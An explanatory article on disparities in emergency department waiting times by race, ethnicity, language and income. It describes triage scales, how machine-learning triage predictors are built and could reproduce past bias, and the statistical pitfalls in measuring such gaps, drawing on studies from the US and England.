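# Racial and socioeconomic disparities in emergency department waiting times and their implications for algorithmic triage

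## How emergency departments order patients and what a triage predictor does

Hospital emergency departments (EDs, or A&E in Britain) take urgent patients without an appointment. More patients usually arrive than the staff can see at once, so a nurse quickly assesses each one and decides how soon that patient needs a doctor. This is called triage. In several countries, researchers have found that patients from some ethnic groups, poorer patients and people who do not speak the main language wait longer, or get a lower priority, than others who seem equally ill. Hospitals are now adopting software that estimates a patient's urgency or chance of admission, much of it built from records of past decisions. This software could preserve, reduce or worsen the existing differences, depending on how the queue works and what the software predicts.

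### From arrival to departure

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and vomiting checks in at 14:00. At 14:10 a triage nurse assesses her and assigns an urgency level, and she then sits in the waiting area. She moves to a treatment room when a bed becomes free at 15:30, and a doctor first examines her at 15:50. She then has blood tests and a scan. At 19:00 the doctor decides to admit her, but no ward has a bed, so she stays in the ED until 01:00. Her visit contains at least six intervals that a study might measure.

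| Interval | Starts at | Ends at | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to initial assessment | Arrival | Triage | 10 min |
| Time to treatment room | Arrival | Placement in a room | 1 h 30 min |
| Waiting time | Arrival | First assessment by a treating clinician | 1 h 50 min |
| Time to decision | Arrival | Decision to admit or discharge | 5 h |
| Boarding | Decision to admit | Departure for the ward | 6 h |
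| Length of stay | Arrival | Departure from the ED | 11 h |

Newspapers and politicians tend to call all of these "waiting". England's best-known target, that 95% of patients should leave A&E within four hours, concerns the last row of the table. The clock runs until the patient leaves the department, regardless of when a clinician first saw them, as the health think tank The King's Fund explains in *What's going on with A&E waiting times*. The official *Provisional Accident and Emergency Quality Indicators for England, March 2026, by provider* also cover time to initial assessment and time to treatment. In University Hospitals Birmingham's *Time to initial assessment in A&E*, the indicator covers only patients who arrive by ambulance, not those who walk in.

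The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes in the United States, is about to introduce a composite measure of emergency care. Under CMS's *Emergency Care Access & Timeliness (HOQR)*, a visit counts against the hospital if the patient waits more than one hour for a treatment room, leaves without an evaluation, boards for more than four hours, or spends more than eight hours in the department altogether. The woman above would meet three of the four conditions. Hospitals may report the measure from January 2027 and must do so from January 2028, according to CMS's *Upcoming Emergency Care Access and Timeliness (ECAT) eCQM*.

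Comparisons between groups of patients depend on which interval is measured. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) reports that Black patients were more likely than White patients to have long stays before admission, but not before discharge. That gap could arise at triage, during diagnosis, or during boarding, when admitted patients wait for a ward bed. Length of stay alone cannot separate these. Measured intervals also depend on how their endpoints are defined. In May, ACEP Now (2026), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, pointed out that a later definition of the "decision to admit" would let hospitals report shorter boarding. The change would make emergency physicians look slower without getting patients to a ward any sooner.

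These intervals do not show the order in which patients are called. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) studied two EDs where staff typically called patients by urgency and, within a level of urgency, by time of arrival. The triage level therefore strongly affects who waits. If a more urgent patient had arrived at 15:25, that patient would have taken the 15:30 bed and the woman with abdominal pain would have kept waiting. Staff did not always follow this order, and the study records who went in ahead of whom, not how many minutes they waited.

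Longer stays in emergency departments are associated with more deaths. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) linked records for 6.7 million people who visited major A&E departments in England in 2021 and 2022, excluding the most critical cases. In *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high after six hours in the department as after two, and 2.1 times as high after twelve. The analysis adjusted for age, past illness, neighbourhood deprivation and many other factors, but ONS had no data on crowding and does not claim that longer stays caused the deaths.

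The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) goes further and estimates that long waits in England were linked to 15,860 excess deaths in 2025. It assumes one extra death for every 72 patients who spend at least twelve hours in a major ED and need a ward bed, and counts 1,141,944 such patients. The newest review, *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* by Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. It pooled 20 studies, but they varied too much for the results to establish a causal link or a threshold beyond which boarding becomes dangerous. Very long stays seem likely to cause some harm, but how much is uncertain. Nearly all of this evidence concerns boarding or total time in the ED, which depend only partly on triage level.

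### The Emergency Severity Index

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments set urgency with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Two emergency physicians devised the scale in 1998, and it runs from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). The nurse works through four decisions, A to D, in a fixed order.

At decision A, the nurse determines whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If so, the nurse assigns level 1 and stops. At decision B, the nurse determines whether the situation is high-risk. The nurse assigns level 2 if the patient is likely to get worse, is newly confused or drowsy, or is in severe pain or distress.

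The nurse assumes everyone else is stable and, at decision C, predicts how many kinds of resource each patient will use before a doctor can send them home or admit them. Patients expected to use no resources are assigned level 5, those expected to use one are assigned level 4, and those expected to use two or more are assigned level 3. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, but tablets do not. At decision D, the nurse checks vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation under 92%, the nurse should reconsider the level and perhaps move the patient up to level 2.

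Judgement weighs most at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A patient who has stopped breathing leaves little to discuss, and the lower levels come from a count, if a forecast one. For "high-risk" the handbook offers long lists of examples and no formula. Some of its worked cases show how fine the line is:

- A woman of 28 has abdominal pain, and her last period was eight weeks ago. Her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. She goes up to level 2, because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.
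- A woman of 34 has abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation. (She is the patient of the invented clock times.) Her heart rate is 102, just over the limit, and her other signs are normal. She stays at level 3.
- A woman of 72 with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite, a heart rate of 105 and 24 breaths a minute. A nurse might put the numbers down to her lungs. The right answer is level 2, since they may also be signs of sepsis, and her steroid medicine can blunt the body's response to infection.

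Pain is even harder to judge, because the patient reports it and the nurse corroborates it by observation, so the score depends on how the patient describes the pain and how the nurse interprets what they see. The nurse should consider level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or more, but doesn't have to assign it. Someone with an injured limb and a pain score of 10 can often wait, but someone in a sickle cell crisis should not. In one study that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, nurses' accuracy at decision B was about 43%.

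Many patients are at the levels on either side of this line. Sangal and colleagues analysed 314,763 visits at levels 2 to 4, of which 34% were at level 2 and 45% at level 3. The current version of the ESI sets no time limits. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* describes the previous version, under which a doctor should see a level-2 patient within ten minutes, while patients at levels 3 to 5 could safely wait for several hours.

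The recorded level also depends partly on conditions in the department. Nurses in crowded departments had tended to let the number of available beds influence the score, and the Emergency Nurses Association removed wording from decision B in 2023 partly to stop this.

Other countries use other scales. In the Manchester Triage System, which began in Britain, the nurse uses a flow chart for the patient's complaint to assign one of five priorities, each with a maximum wait to see a doctor. Sweden's Rapid Emergency Triage and Treatment System (RETTS) assigns a colour-coded priority based on the patient's vital signs or complaint, whichever indicates greater urgency.

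### What a predictor is

A triage predictor is a statistical model that estimates a probability from what staff know about a patient on arrival. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes one project. The emergency physician Dana Sax and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health care provider, set out to build a triage tool from over six million past emergency department visits.

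The model's inputs are the information it uses to make a prediction. At Kaiser they include the presenting complaint and vital signs, and the records can add other illnesses, medicines, earlier hospital stays and housing status. The model's label is the recorded outcome it predicts. The Kaiser team chose three labels: critical illness, admission to hospital, and suitability for a "fast track" that treats patients with minor problems and sends them home quickly.

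Between inputs and label comes the training, which is easiest to see in the simplest common model, logistic regression. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the patient, and converts the sum *s* into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every patient starts at −2.5, that abdominal pain adds 0.4 and that a heart rate above 100 adds 0.7. The 34-year-old woman's sum is then −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of admission of about 20%. A computer finds these numbers by adjusting them until the probabilities fit the known outcomes of past visits as closely as possible. More elaborate models replace the sum with a far more flexible function, but they also use inputs and a label and produce a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the patients with a score of 20% are admitted.

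Training uses only the information about patients' illness that the inputs and label record, so the choice of label determines what the output means. Admission, for instance, is an imperfect measure of urgency. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that some level-1 patients go home from the ED, for example after dangerously low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction. A perfect predictor of admission would give these patients low scores, even though they cannot safely wait. The gap between label and need can also differ between groups, which researchers call label bias.

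Hospitals and ambulance services can put such a probability to three uses, with quite different effects on who waits.

The most direct use of a triage predictor is setting urgency. The Kaiser team expected to show the nurse the patient's estimated risk of each of the three outcomes at triage. If the nurse moves a patient from level 3 to level 2 because of the estimate, that patient goes ahead of every level-3 patient in the waiting room, and each of them waits longer.

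Forecasting admissions to plan beds is a lower-risk use of a triage predictor. If ten people in the waiting area each have a 20% chance of admission, the bed manager can expect to need about two beds. Using this total doesn't change anyone's place in the queue, and it might shorten boarding for everyone. But if staff act on individual scores, such as by requesting ward beds early for the patients who score highest, the other patients may board for longer.

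An ambulance service can also use a predictor to help decide whether a patient needs to go to hospital, which affects who joins the ED queue. A patient the crew leaves at home never appears in the ED's waiting times, even if they badly needed a doctor. This could affect many patients, since 41% of those in the study by Sangal and colleagues came by ambulance.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about these tools starts from need, meaning how much a patient would lose by delay or by going without treatment. No record measures it directly. A disparity is a difference between groups that differences in need do not account for. The argument concludes that a predictor trained on hospital records will reproduce an existing disparity or amplify it, leaving it larger than it was under the practice the predictor replaced. It has four premises:

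1. Past decisions treated patients with equal need unequally.
2. The label or the inputs record those decisions.
3. The model can tell the groups apart, either directly, because group membership is an input, or through proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for something else, as a postcode does for income.
4. The model's output affects whom staff see first or whom they admit.

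## When a difference in waiting time is a disparity

Suppose patients from group A wait an average of 40 minutes to see a doctor, and patients from group B wait 50. The ten-minute difference between these averages is a raw gap. A researcher then fits a statistical model that adjusts for age and presenting complaint, and finds that patients from group B still wait six minutes longer than similar patients from group A. This six-minute difference is an adjusted gap, and its size depends on which factors the model adjusts for.

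The disparity is the difference in waiting time that need does not account for, and neither figure has to match it. Age and complaint are only a rough guide to need, so the disparity could be smaller than six minutes. It could also be larger than ten, if group B's patients were sicker and should have gone in first. Discrimination by staff is a narrower idea, meaning that a nurse or doctor treated patients differently because of their actual or perceived group. A disparity can arise without it, for instance if more of group B live near a slow hospital.

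The National Academies' *Unequal Treatment*, a report requested by the US Congress, makes similar distinctions. Its committee counted a difference in the quality of care as a disparity if it did not come from access to care (such as insurance), clinical need, the appropriateness of treatment or patients' preferences. Some disparities come from the way health systems operate and others from discrimination, which the committee defined broadly enough to include clinical uncertainty. A doctor who has trouble following a patient's account of the symptoms may, without ill will, rely on expectations about "patients like this" and provide treatment that suits the patient less well. The committee stressed that these are not legal definitions, which depend on intent under some laws and on unequal effects under others.

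### Equal treatment for equal need

The word "disparity" assumes that patients with equal need should get equal treatment. Two patients who would be harmed equally by waiting should wait about the same time, whatever their ethnicity, income or language. Patients with greater need should go first, so equal average waits across groups do not prove that a department is fair.

Testing for a disparity requires a measure of need that does not depend on how staff treat each group, enough comparable patients in both groups, and reliable records of group membership. Since no record measures need directly, researchers use substitutes, and choosing them is partly a moral decision. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a factor "allowable" if differences that come from it are fair. Symptoms and medical history usually qualify as allowable in treatment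 decisions, but socioeconomic status does not. If Black patients wait longer because poor patients wait longer, and more Black patients are poor, then adjusting for income removes the gap from the results even though Black patients still wait longer.

Whether to adjust for age is less clear-cut. Jackson discusses high blood pressure in the United States, where Black patients are typically younger than White patients and older patients' blood pressure is harder to control. A comparison that ignores age makes the care of Black patients look better than it is, which is a good reason to adjust. But if a group has more of a condition such as diabetes because of past barriers to care, adjusting for that condition may hide part of the injustice.

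### How age can reverse a gap

*NHS hospital care* (2024), from the British health think tank Nuffield Trust, covers more than 33 million visits to English A&E departments between April 2022 and March 2024. White patients spent about 5 hours 54 minutes in A&E on average, and patients from Black, Asian, mixed and other ethnic groups spent almost an hour less. Among patients under 20, however, Black patients averaged 3 hours 41 minutes and White patients about 3 hours 20 minutes. Black patients had longer stays than White patients up to the age of 40. These figures measure the whole stay from arrival to departure, not the wait for a first assessment.

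Age and admission together produce the reversal. Admitted patients stayed 10 hours 22 minutes on average, against 4 hours 20 minutes for everyone else. At those averages, a group whose admission rate was ten percentage points higher would stay 36 minutes longer on average, even if staff treated everyone identically. England's White population is older than its minority populations, and hospitals admit older patients more often. Older patients also stay longer when they go home the same day.

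Differences in age mix can distort overall averages. Suppose that under-20s stay for their real average times, while all older patients, Black and White, stay 6 hours 30 minutes. Suppose also that under-20s make up 40% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. The overall average is then about 5 hours 22 minutes for Black patients and 5 hours 52 minutes for White patients. White patients appear to be half an hour worse off, although they do not stay longer than Black patients at any age.

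Hospital admissions in England follow the same pattern. Toal, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Health Resource Utilisation and Disparities*, found that in 2019 the Black population had a lower admission rate than the White population, about 25,300 against 28,700 per 100,000 people. The average age at admission was about 43 for Black patients and 57 for White patients. After age standardisation, the Black rate was 1.37 times the White rate. The population figures came from the 2011 census, so growth in the Black population since then probably inflates that ratio somewhat.

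Higher admission rates at a given age could lengthen young Black patients' average stay in A&E. They can't be the whole explanation, because Nuffield Trust found that among admitted patients, Black people of all ages waited longer than White people. It also found that average stays barely differed between rich and poor areas. But it examined these factors separately, without a model that combined age, complaint, severity, hospital and time of arrival. The 21-minute gap among under-20s is a good reason to suspect a disparity, but it does not establish one.

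### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for some factors can hide a disparity. Suppose a nurse tends to give patients from group B ESI level 3 when equally ill patients from group A get level 2, so group B waits longer. A researcher who compares only patients with the same score will find no gap and may conclude that the department is fair. This is over-adjustment, because the researcher has controlled for the scoring step, where the unequal treatment occurred.

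Leaving the score out also causes errors, because triage scores also reflect how ill people are. If group B's patients are less ill on average, a model without the score will wrongly count the resulting difference in waiting time as unfair. The same dilemma applies to the referral route, such as arriving with a letter from a GP, and to the choice of hospital.

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the problem. It uses data from 339,400 visits to a children's ED in Boston to compare the odds of admission, meaning the chance of admission divided by the chance of going home.

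| What the researchers allowed for | Black children's odds of admission, relative to White children's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 |
| Age, past illness, insurance, deprivation, distance from the hospital and other facts about the child | 0.56 |
| All of these, plus triage score, complaint, vital signs, diagnoses and other facts about the visit | 0.77 |

The gap is much smaller in the last row. But after adjustment for what staff knew or could guess at triage, Black children's odds of an "emergent" triage score were also 0.70 times those of White children. If Black children were scored as less urgent than they were, 0.77 understates the disparity, but if they really were less ill, 0.56 overstates it. Even the middle row adjusts for insurance and deprivation, which Jackson would not usually allow.

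Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that over-adjustment can enlarge or reverse a gap, not only shrink it as researchers often assume. In their simulated example, women with more education have a risk of breast cancer two percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raises the difference to 13 points, because educated women smoke less and the adjustment removes that protection. In general, adjustment shrinks the gap if the path through the controlled factor acts in the same direction as the other paths combined, and enlarges or reverses it if that path acts in the opposite direction.

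Something similar may be happening in Boston, where Coggan and colleagues found that Black children tended to have shorter stays than comparable White children. Black children stayed 40 minutes longer than White children if they were admitted, but nine minutes less if they went home. If the hospital sent home some Black children whom it should have admitted, their short stays lowered the overall average and hid the longer delays among those it admitted.

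In *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health*, van Zwieten, Dai and colleagues (2023) examined 84 reviews of how education, income and occupation relate to health. Only 2% of the reviews considered over-adjustment when judging the quality of studies, while 54% considered the opposite error of leaving out a factor that matters.

A gap in waiting times that remains after adjusting for triage level is still informative. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, all 173,856 visits were at ESI level 3. The wait was at least half an hour in 54% of visits by Hispanic patients, 47% by Black patients and 44% by White patients. Differences in triage level cannot have caused these gaps, but differences in need might have, because level 3 is a broad category. The figures also leave out any patient whom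 a nurse wrongly put at another level.

### Gaps within and between hospitals

The hospital is the hardest factor to decide about. Suppose a city has two EDs, North and South, and two groups of 1,000 equally ill patients. Each hospital treats both groups alike.

| | Average wait | Group A patients | Group B patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 min | 800 | 300 |
| South | 90 min | 200 | 700 |

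Across the city, group A waits 42 minutes on average and group B waits 72, even though the two groups have the same average wait within each hospital. The gap arises entirely because the share of patients who go to the slower hospital is 50 percentage points higher in group B. Waits there are 60 minutes longer, which adds 30 minutes (0.5 × 60) to group B's average relative to group A's.

This is still a disparity, since group B's patients need care just as urgently and wait longer for it. The staff of neither ED are discriminating, so retraining the triage nurses would not help, but adding doctors at South would. The National Academies' definition of a disparity excludes differences that come from informed preferences, which could include group B choosing South because its staff speak their language. That seems a weak reason to exclude this difference, since in an emergency most people go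 to the nearest hospital or wherever the ambulance takes them.

Whether to adjust for the hospital depends on who will use the result. An inspector grading South should compare patients within South, because its managers do not control who lives nearby. Jackson warns that without this adjustment, clinics serving marginalised patients can score badly for reasons beyond their control and may start to avoid complex cases. A health authority responsible for the whole city should look at the full 30-minute difference.

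In real data, adjusting for age can reverse a racial difference, and part of the difference can lie between hospitals. *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2022) covered about 690,000 Black and White patients with conditions such as a burst appendix at 432 hospitals in New York, Florida and Pennsylvania. It counted deaths, complications and prolonged stays as adverse events. Before adjustment, the adverse event rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. After adjustment for age and sex it was 1.7 points higher, and after adjustment for all the patient characteristics in the data it was 1.1 points higher. Within hospitals the difference fell to 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The study measured outcomes of care rather than waits, but *Decreased Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency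 Department Wait Time* (Abdulai, Mukhtar and Ehrlich, 2022) also attributes past US gaps in waiting time largely to where minority patients sought care.

The first premise of the argument about predictors is that past decisions treated patients with equal need unequally. In the two-hospital city, no nurse or doctor made an unequal decision. A predictor trained only on South's records would therefore have no unequal treatment to learn, however large the gap in waiting times across the city.

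### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Some researchers use Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to break a gap in waiting times into its components. They fit a separate model of waiting time for each group, then calculate how much of the gap would remain if both groups had the same characteristics.

An invented example with one characteristic, triage level, shows the steps. In group A, 40% of patients are at level 2 and wait 10 minutes, while the rest wait 40 minutes, for an average of 28 minutes. In group B, 30% are at level 2 and also wait 10 minutes, but the rest wait 45 minutes, for an average of 34.5 minutes. The gap between the two averages is 6.5 minutes.

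- Explained part: group B has ten percentage points fewer patients at level 2, and by group A's waits each patient at a lower priority waits 30 minutes longer. That accounts for 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes.
- Unexplained part: the 70% of group B's patients who are not at level 2 wait five minutes longer than their counterparts in group A. That accounts for 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 minutes.

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues applied the method to 310,253 patients at one hospital from 2019 to 2021 in *What explains differences in average wait time in the emergency department*. The median wait to see a practitioner was 9 minutes for White patients, 13 for Black patients and 19 for Hispanic patients. The gaps were wider at the 75th percentile, where the waits were 47, 59 and 78 minutes. The factors in the model explained 73% of the difference in average waits between Black and White patients, and 88% of the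 difference between Hispanic and White patients. Triage level and how the patient arrived contributed most.

The "explained" 73% of the gap is the part that goes along with something in the records, and it may include unfair delays. If nurses gave Black patients lower priority than their condition warranted, the resulting delay would count as explained but would still be a disparity. Mode of arrival is similarly ambiguous, since people may come by car because they are less ill or because they fear the ambulance bill.

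The unexplained 27% does not measure discrimination either. *Clocking Injustice*, a study of American veterans' waits for specialists, describes the unexplained part as often reflecting structural inequalities or discrimination. *Racial inequalities in access to healthcare services in Brazil (2019)* also lists cultural differences and unmeasured socioeconomic factors. In an ED, unrecorded differences in illness can also contribute. Wang and colleagues studied a single hospital, so their percentages exclude any gap between hospitals.

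### Missing and miscoded ethnicity

All of these methods require knowing which group each patient belongs to. In the Nuffield Trust analysis, almost 12% of visits, nearly four million, had no recorded ethnicity. These gaps are not random, and the NHS Race and Health Observatory warns that dropping the incomplete records is likely to bias results and affects minority patients' records most.

Whether missing records could account for the 21-minute gap among under-20s depends on how many young Black patients had no recorded ethnicity. If 12% did, and the White average is correct, those patients would have had to spend only about 46 minutes in A&E on average to close the gap, which is hard to believe. If a quarter did, an average of 2 hours 17 minutes would be enough, which is less far-fetched. The published analysis does not give the share missing for each group.

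Wrong ethnicity codes can also create gaps that do not exist. According to the NHS Race and Health Observatory, a third of patients with several hospital contacts had inconsistent ethnicity codes. Nuffield Trust's *Ethnicity coding in English health service datasets* (2023) found too few patients in specific minority groups, compared with population estimates, and too many under "other". Toal and colleagues calculated an age-standardised admission rate for the "other" group that was more than twice the White rate, and suspected misclassification. Hospital staff had probably recorded as "other" many people who had chosen a specific group in the census, so the researchers were dividing too many admissions by too few people.

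Miscoding can also hide a gap. If Black patients wait 60 minutes on average and White patients 40, but a fifth of the patients whom staff recorded as Black are White, the recorded Black average falls to 56 minutes and the gap shrinks from 20 minutes to 16. The risk varies greatly by group. ONS compared NHS records with the 2021 census and found agreement above 95% for White British people, but below 7% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller people in two national datasets. Waiting-time gaps calculated from such records are therefore very unreliable for the smallest groups.

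Linking databases fills in many missing ethnicity records. In *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, researchers combined general-practice records for over 61 million people with hospital records, and the share of people with no recorded ethnicity fell from 16.7% to 6.1%. Linkage does not show which ethnicity code is right when two records disagree.

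## Waiting times by race, ethnicity and language

The longest series of American waiting times by race comes from the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, in which the US government samples visits at several hundred hospitals. Abdulai and colleagues used it to follow waits from 2003 to 2017. Until 2008, the median wait to see a practitioner grew by 1.3 minutes a year for White patients and 2.0 for Black patients. Waits then fell, at first fastest for minority patients. The Hispanic median fell by 4.7 minutes a year between 2009 and 2012, and the Black median by 3.8 minutes a year between 2008 and 2015. The White median fell by 3.0 minutes a year until 2012 and by 1.7 after that. By the end of 2017, all three medians were below 20 minutes. Abdulai and colleagues concluded that the earlier gaps, which came largely from where minority patients sought care, had disappeared.

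Most later studies of single hospitals nevertheless find gaps of a few minutes, even after adjusting for triage level.

### Mild and severe illness

In 2008, when waits were near their peak, the racial gap in waiting times depended heavily on how ill patients seemed. In *Relationship between racial disparities in ED wait times and illness severity*, Qiao, Powell and colleagues (2015) analysed about 22,500 visits from that year's survey and grouped them by how soon triage staff thought the patient needed a doctor.

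| How soon the patient needed a doctor | Median wait, Black patients | Median wait, other patients | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9 min | 9 min | −8% (could be chance) |
| 1–14 minutes | 19 min | 19 min | +1% (could be chance) |
| 15–60 minutes | 41 min | 35 min | +15% |
| 1–2 hours | 60 min | 44 min | +16% |
| 2–24 hours | 70 min | 44 min | +30% |

The gap grows with the length of the wait as a percentage as well as in minutes, so longer waits alone don't explain the increase. The lack of a gap among the sickest patients is reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise. The data for the top triage level are compatible with anything from a 33% shorter wait to a 17% longer one. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, insurance, season, day of the week and the type and region of the hospital, but not for the individual hospital, so it can't separate the effect of slow hospitals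 from unequal treatment inside them. It also can't detect whether a nurse assigned a patient the wrong triage level.

Another analysis of the survey also complicates the claim that the gaps had gone by 2017. *People of Color Wait Significantly Longer for Less Acute ED Visits* (White, 2021) summarises a study of about 65,000 visits between 2013 and 2017. At the middle level of urgency, Black patients were more likely than White patients to be seen promptly, but those who had to wait waited 13.2% longer. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also more likely to have extremely long waits.

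Medians can hide this pattern. Suppose five White patients wait 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and five Black patients wait 0, 5, 15, 45 and 120 minutes. Both medians are 15 minutes, but the average wait is 24 minutes for the White patients and 37 for the Black patients. So although Abdulai and colleagues found that all the medians fell below 20 minutes, there could still have been a large gap among the patients who waited longest.

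Few newer national figures are available. *Racial disparities in emergency department wait times*, a conference abstract by Braga, McCoy and Hartwell, covers patients with chest pain or shortness of breath in the 2019 to 2021 surveys. Adjusted for age, sex, triage level and whether the area was urban, the wait was about 35 minutes for Black patients and 28 for White patients. The standard errors imply that the true gap could be anywhere from half a minute to 13 minutes. This analysis did not adjust for the hospital either.

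The survey's data on race are also incomplete. According to the CDC, the US public health agency that runs the survey, 18.9% of ED records in 2022 lacked the patient's race. The agency's statisticians fill the gaps with a model's estimates, some of which will be wrong.

### The choice of hospital

*Racial/Ethnic Differences in Pediatric Emergency Department Wait Times* (Johnson, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the hospital can matter. The study used records of 448,563 visits to seven American children's EDs in 2016, where the median wait was 35 minutes. Before any adjustment, Black children waited 27% longer than White children, and Hispanic children waited 33% longer. Adjusting for triage level and mode of arrival cut these gaps to 13% and 17%. Also adjusting for age, sex, insurance, time of day and month reduced them a little further, to 11% and 12%.

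When the researchers controlled for which ED a child visited, the Black–White gap fell to 1%, which could be due to chance, and the Hispanic–White gap fell to 4%. With a median wait of 35 minutes, those gaps are about 20 seconds and a minute and a half. Black children in this study waited longer mainly because more of them went to slow EDs. Hispanic children also waited 3% to 8% longer than comparable White children within five of the seven EDs. Johnson and colleagues suspected language barriers but had no data on language.

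These figures may still understate the gaps inside each ED, because the model adjusts for triage level.

### Gaps inside single hospitals

At Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital in Boston, doctors are supposed to take the next patient from a sorted list on the computer. Emergency calls come first, followed by patients whom staff have flagged as a priority, then patients at ESI levels 1 and 2 who have waited more than an hour. Everyone else follows, sorted by location and length of wait. Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues (2025) expected this system to reduce disparities. In *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, they studied 93,728 visits between July 2021 and June 2023.

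| Patients | Median wait for a physician | Adjusted gap | Median time from physician to decision | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24 min | – | 213 min | – |
| Black | 31 min | 3.2 min | 228 min | 15.0 min |
| Hispanic | 31 min | 3.4 min | 233 min | 21.3 min |
| Asian | 26 min | 0.5 min (could be chance) | 208 min | −1.0 min (could be chance) |
| Prefer English | 25 min | – | 214 min | – |
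| Prefer another language | 33 min | 4.6 min | 234 min | 17.1 min |

The adjustment covers only age, sex and ESI level, which account for more than half of the seven-minute raw gap between Black and White patients. Adding vital signs, complaints and past illness to the model might shrink or widen the remaining gap.

Use of the priority flag may help explain the gap. Staff can raise the flag simply because a patient worries them, and the patient then moves near the top of the list. They did so for 8.8% of White patients and 5.0% of Black and Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds of getting a flag were 28% lower for Black patients and 22% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. For the emergency calls, which depend mostly on fixed criteria such as abnormal vital signs, Black patients' odds were only 12% lower, and Hispanic patients' odds did not clearly differ from White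 patients'. The difference in odds was therefore larger where staff had more discretion, which is consistent with biased judgement, but also with minority patients being less ill in ways that ESI level does not capture.

The longer gap, from physician to decision, comes mostly from admitted patients. Admitted Black patients waited 21 minutes longer for the decision than admitted White patients, while Black patients who went home waited only a minute longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Carreras Tartak and colleagues write that the delays occurred whatever the final decision, but their figures don't show one for Black patients who went home. They suggest that patients without a regular doctor may need more tests because their records contain less information, and may have nobody to request an admission. This would explain why the delay is concentrated among admitted patients.

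In *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain*, Awad, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied 3,925 patients at one Utah hospital between 2019 and 2025. They selected patients by final diagnosis to reduce differences in how ill the groups were. All the patients had chest pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. After adjustment for age, sex, triage level, vital signs and type of clinician, Hispanic patients waited 18.2 minutes and White patients 14.9, a 22% difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

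The same study found no statistically significant gap for Black, Native American or Asian patients, whose adjusted waits were 16.5, 17.7 and 15.1 minutes. Awad and colleagues note that the hospital may treat Black patients equitably. But the study included only 213 Black and 135 Native American patients, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one for Hispanic patients. It also had no data on language, insurance, mode of arrival or crowding.

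These results conflict with the national survey less than they appear to. In 2008 the survey covered 34,143 visits at 353 hospitals, or about 97 visits per hospital. A three-minute gap within a typical hospital would be very hard to detect in so few visits, whereas the Beth Israel data are sufficient to estimate the Black–White gap to within a minute. A gap that "disappeared" in the survey may therefore have become too small for the survey to detect. The periods also differ. The long national series ends in 2017, and most of the hospital records come from 2019 or later, when waits had become longer again in many departments.

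The hospitals are not a random sample either. Most are large teaching hospitals, and researchers who look for a gap and find none may be less likely to publish. A typical American hospital could well have a smaller gap than Beth Israel, or none. The national survey was not designed to show whether patients in the same hospital wait equally long, so its findings do not contradict those from single hospitals.

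### Boarding in Boston

Two Boston studies examine what happens after the decision to admit. Olson, Fessehaie and colleagues (2025), in *Waiting for a hospital bed*, followed 38,766 adults admitted to general medical wards at two hospitals between 2018 and 2024. About a third boarded (waited in the emergency department for a bed) for four hours or more. Black patients had 9% higher odds than White patients of boarding that long, after adjustment for age, sex, employment, other illnesses, triage level, mode of arrival, infection precautions and the timing of admission. The median boarding time was seven minutes longer for Black patients than for White patients. Hispanic patients boarded about as long as White patients.

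When Olson and colleagues also adjusted for insurance, the Black–White gap was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the delay arises partly through insurance or something associated with it, which does not make the delay fair.

Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors*, chose a hospital that assigns beds by a standard procedure. An algorithm ranks patients mainly by how long ago staff requested a bed for them, and matches them to beds by criteria such as level of care and need for isolation. Nurses can still raise a patient's priority for clinical reasons, and doctors choose between two kinds of ward team, one of which usually has beds sooner.

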